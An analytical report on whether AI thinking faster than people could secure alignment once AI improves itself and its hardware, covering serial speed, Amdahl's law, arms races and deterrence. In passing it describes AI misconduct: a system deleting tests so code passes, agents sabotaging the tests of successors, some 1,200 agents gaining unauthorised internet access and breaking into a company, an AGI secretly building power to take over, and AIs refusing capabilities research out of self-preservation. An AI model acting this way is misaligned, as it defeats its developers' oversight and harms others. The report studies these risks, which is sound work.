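# Can alignment be secured in the short period after AI begins to improve itself and design its own hardware?

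## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the research organisation Apollo Research note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that no AI company has yet found a clear way to train systems to be reliably aligned. The same companies are giving AI systems a growing share of the work of building their successors. Some writers hope that AI systems, by thinking many times faster than people, could do decades of alignment research within months and finish it before a misaligned system gets beyond human control.

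Suppose an AI system can do AI research and design computer chips, and that it thinks 50 times faster than a person. The people who run it have one calendar year before a rival's system, or this system's own successor, may escape control. Is that enough time to make alignment secure?

The figure of 50 is only an illustration, but it has a precedent. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, 300,000 copies of an AI researcher run at about 50 times human speed by September 2027. The other words in the question need more care because several have more than one meaning.

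### Alignment

A programmer asks an AI system to work on a faulty program until it passes its tests. An aligned system repairs the program, but a misaligned one might make the failures disappear by deleting the tests.

That example uses "alignment" in a narrow sense, but many people use the word more broadly. The essay *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* distinguishes two of its meanings. Aimability means building AI systems that do what their creator or user intends, whether that is good or bad. Goalcraft means choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. Another essay, *The problem with the word alignment*, lists six problems that different groups call "the alignment problem", including preventing a takeover by AI agents, making AI reasoning intelligible to people, and bringing about good long-term outcomes for society.

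Here alignment means aimability. Under this definition, a system that helps its owner rig an election because he asked it to counts as aligned. One aligned system therefore does not make the world safe, so the opening question needs a stronger term. Secure alignment is a lasting state in which present AI systems are aligned, their successors will be too, and no one else can cause a catastrophe with a misaligned system. This is a working term, since writers disagree about what "alignment" covers and have no settled meaning for "secure alignment" either.

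### Self-improvement and its two loops

Self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. One generation can design and train the next, so no system has to rewrite itself while it runs. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) trace the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. He reasoned in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine than itself.

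AI can improve itself through software. For example, an AI system finds a way to train a model with half the computation. Its developer uses the freed computation to train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model finds a way to reduce the computation further. The software loop is this cycle of improving algorithms and training new models on existing chips.

In the hardware loop, the gain comes from better chips or more of them. For example, an AI system designs a faster chip, a factory makes it, and AI systems running on the new chip design its successor sooner. Davidson and colleagues divide this loop in two. AI can improve chip technology, mostly through research and design, or it can increase chip production, which in its full version means robots that mine the materials and build and operate the factories.

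The loops run at different speeds. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a leading new model takes about three months, and adjusting a model that is already trained takes much less. Getting a new chip technology into existing factories and making a useful stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) likewise write that a developer can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually has to wait for manufacturing and construction.

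People can take part in either loop to varying degrees. Handoff is the transfer of research work, the review of that work, and decisions about it from people to AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues treat these three parts separately because a company can let AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) run all its experiments and still keep for itself the decision to train or release a model. In late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them and, by Anthropic's own count, lead about a quarter of that company's AI research, while people still set the broad direction and make the most important decisions. Almost all the evidence for this comes from patchy, voluntary company disclosures. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out this weakness.

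Automated alignment research is alignment research done mostly by AI systems. A small example is an AI system designing a test for deception in another model, running it and writing up the result.

### Serial speed, throughput and research time

A mathematician who manages one step a day needs almost three years to finish a thousand-step proof in which each step uses the result of the one before. A thousand such mathematicians could not finish it in a day, because 999 of them would have nothing to start from, but one who thinks a thousand times faster might. If the task were to read a thousand unrelated transcripts and mark the lies in them, the thousand would do as well as the one fast mathematician.

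Serial speed is how fast one AI system carries out a chain of steps in which each step depends on the last. Throughput is how much work many AI systems complete in parallel in a given time. *AI 2027* describes 300,000 copies running at 50 times human speed. If each copy does what one person would do at that speed, together they do as much work in a year as 15 million people, but no single line of thought gets further in that year than one person would get in 50 years. The scenario also treats the two as a trade-off, since a given stock of chips can run more copies slowly or fewer copies fast.

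Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a team trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, adds that more researchers help only if they divide the work and can combine the results; a second copy of the same paper adds nothing. He applies the point to AI research, where more chips let a company run more experiments in parallel, but shortening a single chain of computations takes a technological advance such as a faster chip. Another factory making the existing chip therefore increases throughput but not serial speed.

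Because researchers can differ in serial speed, time can be counted in two ways. Calendar time is the same for everyone, while research time is time as the researcher experiences it. At 50 times human speed, a calendar day is about seven weeks of research time, a calendar week is nearly a year, and a calendar year is 50 years.

Conversely, a training run that lasts three months on the calendar lasts twelve and a half years for an AI researcher who must wait for the result. The unaccelerated share is the part of a task that faster thinking does not shorten, such as training runs, physical experiments and human decisions. Anthropic encountered a modest case when its model Claude began writing so much code that human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

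A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the size of the effect, and Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific research. Write *S* for the factor by which thinking speeds up and *u* for the unaccelerated share of the original working time. The whole task then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*u* + (1 − *u*)/*S*).

If *S* is 50 and a tenth of the work is not accelerated, the task goes about 8.5 times faster. If a hundredth is not accelerated, it goes about 34 times faster. Even with infinitely fast thought, the limits would be 10 and 100 times. Duraisamy himself calls the analysis simplistic because it assumes fixed proportions, and researchers who think fast may well find ways to use fewer or shorter experiments.

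Serial speed is therefore not the same as the speed of AI progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about an Anthropic model's effect on the company's own staff, Redwood Research guesses that speeding up the researchers' labour about fivefold would double the overall pace of progress.

### The window

The window is the calendar time from when AI can improve itself and design new hardware until either alignment is secure or humans permanently lose control.

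The period begins only when AI can both improve itself and design its own hardware. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research before chip research, partly because AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the training data themselves, while much knowledge of chip making passes from master to apprentice in other firms. If they are right, AI will already be improving its own software when the period begins. The period will have no exact start date, because both abilities develop gradually.

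The window closes well if people and AI systems reach secure alignment, and badly if people permanently lose control, whether to a successor of the system they were working with or to a system that somebody else built. It stays open after harmful events that people can still contain, perhaps with heavy losses. Pistillo and colleagues call such events "bounded loss of control". In July 2026, for example, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had set to work on separate security tests coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as Chan and colleagues recount.

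It may also be hard to date the point at which people lose control of AI, because they might lose it some time before they notice. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic describes how misalignment that is rare at first could compound, becoming more frequent and less understood until people can no longer control the systems. Pistillo and colleagues describe one way this could happen. A misaligned AI agent influences the training of its successor and sabotages the tests that would have exposed the misalignment, so each generation passes it to the next.

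### Four questions

These terms turn the opening question into a calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that the longest chain of dependent steps in the remaining alignment research would take people 30 years. If the whole chain runs at 50 times human speed, it takes a little over seven months. If one per cent of it is unaccelerated, it takes almost eleven months, which still fits into the year. If five per cent is, it takes just over two years. No one knows the real length of the chain, and Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would hold back even ordinary AI research.

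The claim that faster thinking gives AI enough time to secure alignment can nevertheless be split into four questions on which there is evidence.

1. How fast can AI think? What counts is serial speed on research, compared with a person doing the same work.

2. How soon can hardware make it faster? If new chips double the speed from 50 to 100 halfway through a one-year window, the year holds 75 years of research time in place of 50. If they arrive in the fourteenth month, they add nothing.

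3. How long does the window last? The single year in the example is an assumption, and a second year would add as much research time as a doubling of speed from the start.

4. Can people trust the research done in it? The sum above counts years of work and leaves out their quality. If AI systems do most of the alignment research, someone has to tell a sound result from one that only looks sound, when the system that produced it may itself be misaligned.

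## The argument that faster thinking gives AI enough time

Conjecture's *AGI in sight* (2023) gave a significant probability to artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years and warned that people were losing the race to make it safe. AGI has no settled definition, but here it means an AI system that can do research as well as people can. In a long discussion of the essay on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, one commenter suggested that even if people had too little time left to solve alignment, the first AGIs might have enough, because they would think much faster.

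A second LessWrong discussion, under the essay *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, covers how the extra speed would work. AI companies have had a similar hope. According to *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, their best guess at a plan is to train models on human feedback for as long as that works, then get "minimally-aligned AGIs" to help with alignment research when time is running out.

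### The steps of the argument

Comments from the two discussions fit together into an argument of five steps.

1. The first AI systems that can do research will think many times faster than people.
2. If developers build them from language models, they will resemble people closely enough to want the kind of alignment that people want.
3. Research will then move at their speed, so a period too short for people to solve alignment will hold decades of research time for AI.
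4. AI can use some of that time to make itself faster still.
5. AI may therefore secure alignment before a misaligned successor gets beyond control.

AI already writes prose and code far faster than any person. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that AI should keep this advantage once it can do everything the cleverest people can. That seems plausible, but an AI that writes quickly may still need many attempts to solve a hard problem, and only measurement can show how much sooner than a person it would succeed.

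The claim about human likeness is weaker. Language models start out by imitating human text, so a commenter under *AGI in sight* thinks the characters they play have some chance of staying human-like, even after the models learn from a great deal of their own writing. This depends on developers not taking them too far from that origin with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results. The commenter concedes that this is hardly a theory of alignment. Developers rely much more on reinforcement learning now than they did in 2023, so the condition has become harder to meet.

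Even a well-meaning AI could build a successor that is not, just as well-meaning people could, so the argument needs the steps about time. In the second discussion, a defender of the argument predicts that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work) will come within a year of the first AI able to do AI research, unless someone deliberately holds it back. The defender considers this much the same bet as superintelligence by 2100, because AI thinks faster and would fit decades of research into that year. The prediction both supports and threatens the hope that AI will have enough time, because those decades of research would include the work that produces the dangerous successor.

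The defender also expects each gain in speed to help produce the next. AI would first improve the software that trains and runs AI, perhaps with one more long training run, and the improved systems would then work faster than the ones that designed the changes. Existing chips limit how fast AI can think, but the defender thinks that limit is far above human speed. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, similarly says that an AI might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon lead to a thousand AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people.

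Whether faster thinking is safe depends partly on how the AI gains its speed. Engineers can run the same model on a faster chip without changing its goals, but if they train a new model that thinks faster, they have made a successor that they need to align before they can rely on it. An AI that uses its head start to retrain itself may therefore create a successor before it has done the alignment work that the extra time was meant for.

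The commenter on *AGI in sight* concludes only that the first AGIs might have an opportunity to do something about alignment, and expects them to face the same competitive pressure to hurry that people face.

### Diminishing returns and slow experiments

A sceptic in the second discussion doubts that thinking 50 times faster produces 50 times the progress, and points to chess. Chess programs gain strength roughly with the logarithm of the time they have to search for a move, so each doubling of the time adds about the same number of rating points. Multiplying the time by 50 therefore adds only between five and six times as many points as doubling it. The sceptic does not claim to know whether research works like chess, but suspects that it may be worse, since experimental data may come in at a fixed rate and leave a fast thinker to fill the time with simulations.

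The defender replies that progress can be measured by the years people would have needed to make it. The theories of 2110 may be little better than those of 2100, but both would be much better than those of 2030. An AI that produced either in 2031 would have brought forward most of a century of progress. To estimate how long AI would take to reach a result, the defender divides the time people would have needed by AI's speed relative to theirs.

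This is a good answer to the chess example. If people would need 30 years to solve a problem, that estimate already includes the effect of ideas getting harder to find towards the end, so it would be a mistake to subtract for it again. Research also accumulates, unlike a search for one chess move, since a theorem proved in the second year can still be used in the twentieth.

Dividing all 30 years by 50 does not resolve the objection about experiments, because it ignores the part of the work that faster thinking does not speed up. The defender also assumes that a year of research by the AI is worth a year of research by a person, which is true only if the AI thinks as well as the person.

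In the same exchange, the sceptic raises a more specific worry about experiments: AI might have to try out many candidate designs to find one for superintelligence. It could begin with small models, but it would still have to train and test each one. The sceptic asks what would happen if there were 10,000 failures and each test needed a model as large as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. If a company can run 100 such tests at once and each takes a week, the 10,000 tests will take almost two years, however fast the AI thinks.

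The sceptic meant this as an objection to superintelligence within a year, but it also offers some hope for alignment. If failed training runs delay the dangerous successor by two years, alignment research gets two more years, and any of it that consists mainly of thinking can continue in the meantime. The failed runs hold back alignment research only to the extent that it also needs large training runs.

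Computing power may also limit the number of fast researchers. One commenter guesses that matching one human brain takes 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that Nvidia would make two million of them in 2024. Those chips would match 25,000 human brains, or run 2,500 minds somewhat better than the best people if each needs ten times as much computing power. The commenter has little confidence in these numbers, which cover only one year's production of one chip. The defender answers that a company with enough chips to train such a model has enough to run many copies of it. The defender adds that additional copies bring diminishing returns, while work on theory and software speeds up in proportion to serial speed.

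Another objection is that AI may at first add only a little to human research, and that even a tenfold increase in output might come mostly from having many AI researchers, each no better than a good human one. If so, early AI would get much more work done in parallel but would not get through successive steps much faster, and the argument would fail for any problem that has to be solved one step after another.

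### Soares's case for long serial research

Nate Soares thinks alignment is such a problem. In *A note about differential technological development*, he argues against researchers who justify advancing AI's capabilities by saying that their work advances alignment even more.

He gives a deliberately simple model. Suppose that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces, for example with 180 people working for five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces, which different researchers can work on at the same time, but adding researchers can't make any piece finish sooner. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Work that brings AGI forward by two years would then leave too little time to finish the 25-year pieces, even if it also completed all 900 of the other person-years.

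Soares thinks that much real research is like the 25-year pieces. Many people can watch an AI system's behaviour in parallel, and with good enough tools a large group might work out how it thinks. But he compares finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals to Einstein's development of general relativity, which he doubts could have happened without years of concentrated work by one person. He also says a field often builds on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in the old methods but not attached to them, finds a better approach. If alignment needs three such rounds, people will struggle to complete them in five years.

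Soares imagines a conscientious capability researcher replying that the best researchers will turn to alignment once AGI is near, so the few remaining years will contain many researcher-years. He answers that this helps only if little of the work is serial. I think this is a sound argument against leaving alignment to many people at the last minute.

Soares's argument that some research is hard to hurry has much less force against fast AI researchers. At 50 times human speed, a 25-year piece of research takes six months and a five-year piece takes about five weeks. Finishing all 1,000 person-years of work in 25 years of research time would take 40 researchers. If giving each AI more chips makes it think faster, as *AI 2027* assumes, the commenter's 25,000 human equivalents could instead be 500 researchers at 50 times human speed. Faster thinking could speed up theoretical work the most, which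 is the kind Soares considers hardest to hurry.

His point about generations may still apply when the researchers are AIs. An AI with a slightly wrong concept of the problem could do 25 years of research in six months, build all of it on that mistake, and reach the wrong answer. A fresh copy of the same model might notice the mistake, or might repeat it because it had the same training. If a new point of view requires a newly trained model, three rounds of training would take about nine months, based on Davidson and colleagues' estimate of three months per training run. Faster thinking would not shorten this unless it also led to a quicker way to train.

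Soares and Yudkowsky do not expect AI's speed to save anyone. On the page of their website where they predict that AIs will think thousands of times faster than people, they also repeat that alignment needs serial effort. The reason they give there is that nobody is close to knowing how to grow AIs that robustly care about what their designers want. This is an objection to trusting AIs to do the research, and it applies however much time they have.

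### How long 30 years of research would take

The defender's method of dividing by speed is correct when every part of the work speeds up. For the other cases, Amdahl's law gives the calendar time of a task that takes *D* years at human speed:

*D* × [*u* + (1 − *u*)/*S*] years.

As before, *u* is the unaccelerated share and *S* is the factor by which thinking speeds up. The table extends the earlier example of a 30-year task to higher speeds and a larger share:

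| Unaccelerated share | At 50 times human speed | At 1,000 times | At unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 months | 11 days | no minimum |
| 1% | 11 months | 4 months | 3.6 months |
| 5% | 2.1 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 10% | 3.5 years | 3 years | 3 years |

If five per cent of the work cannbe sped up, the 30 years include a year and a half of waiting, however fast the AI thinks. At 50 times human speed, the thinking takes another seven months. Doubling the speed to 100 saves about three and a half months. Cutting the slow work by a fifth, from five per cent to four, saves about the same. Beyond a certain speed, then, an AI researcher can save more time by finding ways to do without experiments than by thinking faster.

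At 50 times human speed, the 30-year task fits into a one-year window only if the share of the work that cannot be sped up is below about 1.4 per cent, or five months. At unlimited speed, the share could rise to 3.3 per cent, or one year. Nobody knows the true share for alignment research. It might be close to zero for work with pencil and paper, but five per cent may well be too low for research that requires testing ideas on large models.

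### When capability research speeds up as well

All these calculations assume that alignment research gets faster while the end of the window stays fixed. But an AI that can do alignment research can probably also do research that makes AI more capable, and the same speed helps with both.

If AI speeds up alignment and capability research equally, whichever would have finished first still does. Suppose that, at human speed, alignment needs 30 more years of research, and capability research needs ten to produce a successor that people cannot control. If AI does all the work in both fields 50 times faster, the successor arrives after 2.4 months, while secure alignment would have taken 7.2 months.

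The ten-year figure, like the 30, is invented, and it could be too high. One commenter in the second discussion distinguishes how fast AI's abilities can grow from how fast people can lose, and thinks a system barely superhuman at strategy and hacking could win by copying itself onto poorly protected computers and planning its next moves there. If so, capability research would need to make less progress than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

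Alignment research can finish before capability research if it contains less work that AI cannot speed up. This would be the case if five per cent of alignment's 30 years could not be accelerated, compared with 20 per cent of capability research's ten years, because capability research needs more large training runs. At 50 times human speed, alignment would take 2.07 years and capability research 2.16, so alignment would finish about a month earlier. Below 41 times human speed, it would finish second. At much higher speeds, the thinking would take almost no time and the outcome would depend on the slow work, which takes a year and a half for alignment and two years for capability research.

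If ten per cent of alignment research, rather than five, cannot be accelerated, it includes three years of slow work and finishes after capability research at every speed. When AI thinks very fast, the kind of research with less waiting therefore has the advantage. Soares's theoretical work would benefit from this. Research that examines each new model for signs of misalignment would be at a disadvantage, because it cannot start until capability researchers have trained the model and then needs time for its own experiments.

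### What does not speed up equally

The most obvious delay comes from waiting for people. An AI researcher working at 50 times human speed loses almost two years of research time if it waits two weeks for a human review. If a company reviews every alignment result carefully but approves capability improvements based on a test score, it slows alignment research when it should be slowing capability research. The defender in the second discussion concludes that the process cannot involve people to any significant degree unless it takes much longer, in which case other AIs may overtake it. On that view, a developer can make time for oversight only by using up some of its lead over rivals.

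The value of a lead depends on the rivals. If a rival still relies on human researchers and needs another calendar year to build a dangerous system, an AI that thinks at 50 times human speed has 50 years of research time to prepare, and the argument holds. If the rival has a similar AI, it gets 50 years of research time too. Extra time can also go to the wrong approach. The commenter under *AGI in sight* thinks that language models may be possible to align, that some competing designs are not, and that more time for theory would help both, so the net effect is uncertain.

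Chip manufacturing could slow capability research. If a dangerous successor needs chips that do not exist yet, it cannot be built until they are made, while work on alignment theory can continue without them. This protection disappears if better software on existing chips is enough. Faster hardware, once it arrives, helps both capability and alignment research. Another LessWrong commenter says the length of time is not the issue. The commenter suggests that the first AGIs might need a couple of years to get hardware of their own design, if they can refrain from building something misaligned before then, and that the outcome, good or bad, would then be settled within weeks.

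That leaves the division of effort, which people and AI systems can choose. In the example with 30 years of alignment research and ten of capability research, alignment finishes first only if capability research goes at less than a third of the pace of alignment research. Faster research doesn't change this ratio, but it shortens the delay. At human speed, somebody would have to hold back the dangerous successor for 20 years after it could have been ready. At 50 times human speed, with no slow work, the delay would be less than five months. This is the best case for the argument from speed, since a company or government that would never accept a delay of 20 years might accept one of five months.

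One of the two endings of *AI 2027* depends on such a plan. In that ending, the developers pause voluntarily and solve alignment at the last minute. But in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo calls this a "terrifying path" and warns against aiming for it.

AIs doing research also might not choose restraint if the choice were theirs. One LessWrong commenter assigns most of the probability of disaster to AGIs that care about alignment about as much as people do and give in to the same pressure to build something more capable, only faster and more recklessly. Another replied that the first AGIs would find it easier to agree among themselves because they would be fewer and cleverer than human researchers. They might if they were free to make agreements, but AIs that belong to competing companies would first need their owners' permission to slow down.

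## When alignment would count as secure

The calculations so far cover the time until alignment is secure, and they assume that someone could tell when it was. The commenter on *AGI in sight* who suggested that the first AGIs might have enough time wrote that solving alignment is much harder than being aligned, because it means ruling out catastrophic misalignment everywhere from then on. Even if the first AGIs were aligned from the start, that alone would not stop someone from building a misaligned one later. The commenter would like to give the problem moon-sized computers and millions of years of research, but expects competition to rule that out.

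In this report, alignment counts as secure when present systems are aligned, they build aligned successors, and nobody else can cause a catastrophe with a misaligned system. Suppose a company has an AI that does exactly what the company intends. The second condition fails if the company asks it to train a faster version, and that version learns to pass the safety tests without having the goals they were meant to check. Even if every version is aligned, the third condition could fail if the company publishes one and a stranger retrains it. One LessWrong commenter points out that anyone today can easily remove the good values from an openly released model and keep nearly all of its abilities.

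Research may show whether a given system is aligned and how to build an aligned successor. But how other people use their own computers depends on what they want and what they can do without being stopped or punished.

### Who would gain by breaking it

In game theory, a situation is an equilibrium if no participant can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Secure alignment has to meet a similar condition. A company might release its next AI system before finishing its checks in order to win customers, and a government might do the same in the hope of military dominance. If either would gain from building a system carelessly, secure alignment requires something to stop them as well as the knowledge of how to build a safe one.

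*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers two countries that each choose whether to race, which means letting the wish to get AGI first govern their AI policy. It gives numerical payoffs under three views of what a race would bring. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| Outcome for one country | Common view | Counting the risks of a race | Also doubting the prize |
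|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

On the common view, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. Risks such as loss of control and preventive war make a race worse for both, but each is still tempted to race while the other holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that winning may not bring the power to dominate, because a rival can steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres, and the winner may lose control of its own AI. That makes racing alone less rewarding, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.

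It is a weak one. With the payoffs in the last column, a country loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains a point if its rival races, so any suspicion that the rival will race is a reason to race. A penalty would help. Suppose other countries impose sanctions that take half a point from a country that races, whatever its rival does. Restraint is then the better choice as long as the country thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to race. If the penalty is more than one point, restraint is always the better choice.

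Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that each country is partly responsible for the suspicion. A country that races convinces its rival that it has to race too, so the belief that a race is inevitable can cause one.

### Lasting and recovering

An equilibrium can still be easy to upset. The definition covers what happens when one participant considers a change while the others carry on as before, but not accidents, inventions or changes of government. Two equilibria may look equally calm until a company secretly trains a dangerous model. In one, inspectors notice and shut the project down, and everyone goes back to the old rules. In the other, rivals hear of it, decide that the rules have failed and start secret projects of their own.

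Alignment that lasts only until the next disturbance will eventually fail. If every year brings a one per cent chance of a breakdown that nobody can repair, the chance of avoiding one is 37 per cent over a century and close to zero over a thousand years. If the yearly risk starts at one per cent but halves every ten years, the chance of never having one is about 86 per cent. Alignment can therefore be secure for good without being perfectly safe in any one year, provided that the risk keeps falling.

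Fast research could raise the chance of a breakdown, because research produces new weapons and new ways of training AI. Suppose the chance is one per cent for each year of research at human speed. If AI does research 50 times faster, the chance of a breakdown within a calendar year is almost 40 per cent. AI can speed up repairs by the same factor, but only if they consist of thinking.

Alignment often won't count as secure in the short period after AI begins to improve itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a thought experiment in which the discoveries and upheavals of the past century happen ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. At 50 times the speed, the crisis would last about six hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought even a 24-hour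 limit would have led to a much riskier decision.

### The argument that whoever attacks first wins

One writer on LessWrong thinks the first AGIs can probably be aligned but fears that people may die anyway. The writer expects these AGIs to follow orders, partly because obedience seems easier to achieve than good values and partly because the people in charge like power. An owner could use the first AGI to stop anyone else from building one (a "pivotal act"). But if AI improves gradually, the first AGI will have no miraculous weapon for doing so. It would have to hack into rival projects and then monitor the whole world, which might fail or start a nuclear war, and its owner may not dare to try.

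More and more owners would then have AGIs that can improve themselves. Sooner or later, one owner tells an AGI to hide, make itself more capable and take over. It could build self-replicating factories underground or far from Earth, and come out once it had a weapon that nobody could counter. The writer thinks that setting off explosions by surprise is easier than preventing them, so whoever attacks first probably wins. This makes the situation a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players.

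An obedient AI that conquers the world for its owner is still aligned in the sense of aimability, so such a conquest would not by itself break any of the three conditions. But the fear of conquest might, because an owner who expects an attack cannot spend months checking each successor, and an unchecked successor may be misaligned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the pace of development, AI systems at each level of ability have half as long to contribute to safety research before more capable ones replace them.

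The most direct reply on LessWrong is that two parts of the argument conflict. If the first attacker wins, it can prevent anyone else from building an AGI, so a pivotal act was possible after all. If it can't prevent that, it hasn't really won. The writer answers that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, that owners may put it off until only worse options remain, and that the worst owner may be the one who acts. The danger remains under this answer, but AGIs spreading without end becomes less plausible, since a decisive attack would leave one owner in charge. Another commenter distinguishes between taking control of the world forever and stopping others from taking it for the foreseeable future. The second may be much easier, and would be enough for an owner who only wants protection.

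Whether attackers have so large an advantage is also uncertain. One commenter sees it in biotechnology but doubts that it extends to other fields. If most attacks fail, restraint becomes a safer choice. But good network security does little to protect against engineered diseases, so an advantage for attackers in one field may be enough to make restraint unsafe.

Others expect better advice to help. Every owner would have a superhuman adviser, which should tell them if a fight for total control is likely to end in disaster while a deal would leave everyone better off. This would prevent wars that start from a misunderstanding, and might reveal deals that no human diplomat had thought of. It would not solve a true prisoner's dilemma, because the players already know that they would all gain from restraint.

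After the discussion, the writer concluded that a handful of superintelligent AIs under a few governments could coexist for a time, but that coexisting indefinitely would require ways to cooperate that nobody has yet proposed. The writer's remaining hope was that the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI would be alarmed enough to declare a worldwide moratorium and use the AGI to enforce it.

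Another commenter thinks people are more likely to lose control peacefully, by handing over a little more autonomy each time an AI becomes able to use it, until most of the important participants are AIs. A defence against surprise attacks would not prevent this, because there is no attack and each handoff benefits whoever makes it.

### Whether AIs would refuse to build successors

The race might stop if the AIs themselves refused to do capabilities research. The essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that they should, and is addressed partly to future AI systems. An AI that does this research is building its own replacement. Its company will try to shape the replacement's goals, may well fail, and will then discard the older model. An AI that cares about its own survival, or about almost any goal its successor might not share, therefore has a reason to refuse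 until someone knows how to align successors reliably.

People playing AIs in tabletop exercises have sometimes reached the same conclusion. A commenter on the essay describes a game in which all the AIs were misaligned and refused to improve themselves because they did not expect to control the result. In a game based on *AI 2027*, the American AI refused to do capability research until people it trusted were in charge, but was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime. These games show how people think the incentives work, and an AI may act differently.

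Another commenter expects AIs to reason much as companies do now. An AI may think that if it refuses, some other company's AI will go ahead anyway. Developers also select for AIs that are productive at research, and an AI is more productive if it believes today's alignment methods will work on its successor. So even an AI that would prefer everyone to stop could face a prisoner's dilemma.

People race largely because they are unsure whether the danger is real. More capable AIs will be less uncertain about this and better at making agreements, while human abilities stay the same. An AI that knew that racing while others held back would end in losing control would prefer mutual restraint, which would make restraint a much more stable equilibrium. This is a good reason to expect AIs to do better than people at avoiding a race if the danger is as great as it seems.

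Another commenter guesses that the first AI as good at research as a top human will easily find ways to become more capable while keeping its character, for example by designing its own course of study. If so, it would have no reason to refuse to improve itself. The commenter also thinks a lead of a few months could let such an AI improve itself carefully and still stay ahead of less careful rivals.

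An AI can refuse work at AI speed, but what happens next depends on its developer. The company can retrain the model until it complies, or use monitoring methods that catch it holding back effort. One commenter finds it hard to imagine a company pausing because its automated alignment researcher recommends it, since the best arguments may be hard for people to follow and the staff will want to continue. Refusal also conflicts with the definition of alignment, because an AI that refuses work its developer intends it to do is, to that extent, misaligned. Refusal can be part of secure alignment only if developers decide to build it in, and rival developers would have to make the same decision, at human speed.

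### One dominant actor

If AIs cannot be relied on to refuse, someone else has to stop careless developers. A single government or company could try to do so by force. AI would speed up much of the work, from finding flaws in rivals' software to watching for forbidden training runs. But the decision to act, any occupation of data centres and other governments' responses would still happen at human speed.

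Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that the attempt would get that far, because satellites could easily spot a national project to build superintelligence and rivals would have strong reasons to attack it before it finished. They also fear that officials in a race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

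The leader may not stay ahead for long either. Even with 50 years of research behind it, it could lose most of its advantage as soon as a rival copied its model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level protects against the most determined attacks by powerful states. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three.

If domination succeeded, nobody else could cause a catastrophe with a misaligned AI, but safety would depend on whether the dominant actor's own systems were aligned. No rival would be left to expose that actor's mistakes or resist their consequences. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that people might seize power with an AI's help before an AI could do so by itself, because it is easier for an AI to help people who already have some power than to seize power alone.

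### Deterrence between states

Hendrycks and colleagues would rather keep several powers in place, each able to stop the others. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival making a bid for superintelligence would begin with espionage, then secretly sabotage training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres, and use missiles only if all this failed. If every state expects this response, none has much to gain by making a bid. Moving data centres deep underground would not protect them, since construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

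If a state breaks the rule, other states could sabotage its project and return everyone to roughly where they were before. This works only if the other states find out in time and the sabotage doesn't lead to war. AI can search for signs of a secret project and prepare a cyberattack at its own speed, but officials still have to decide whether the evidence justifies an attack, and the project keeps advancing at AI speed while they deliberate.

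Critics have raised both points. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. David Abecassis argues that AI could improve itself to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree to intervene at an earlier point. Deterrence therefore works best when the window is long, and may fail when it is short, which is when people most need extra time.

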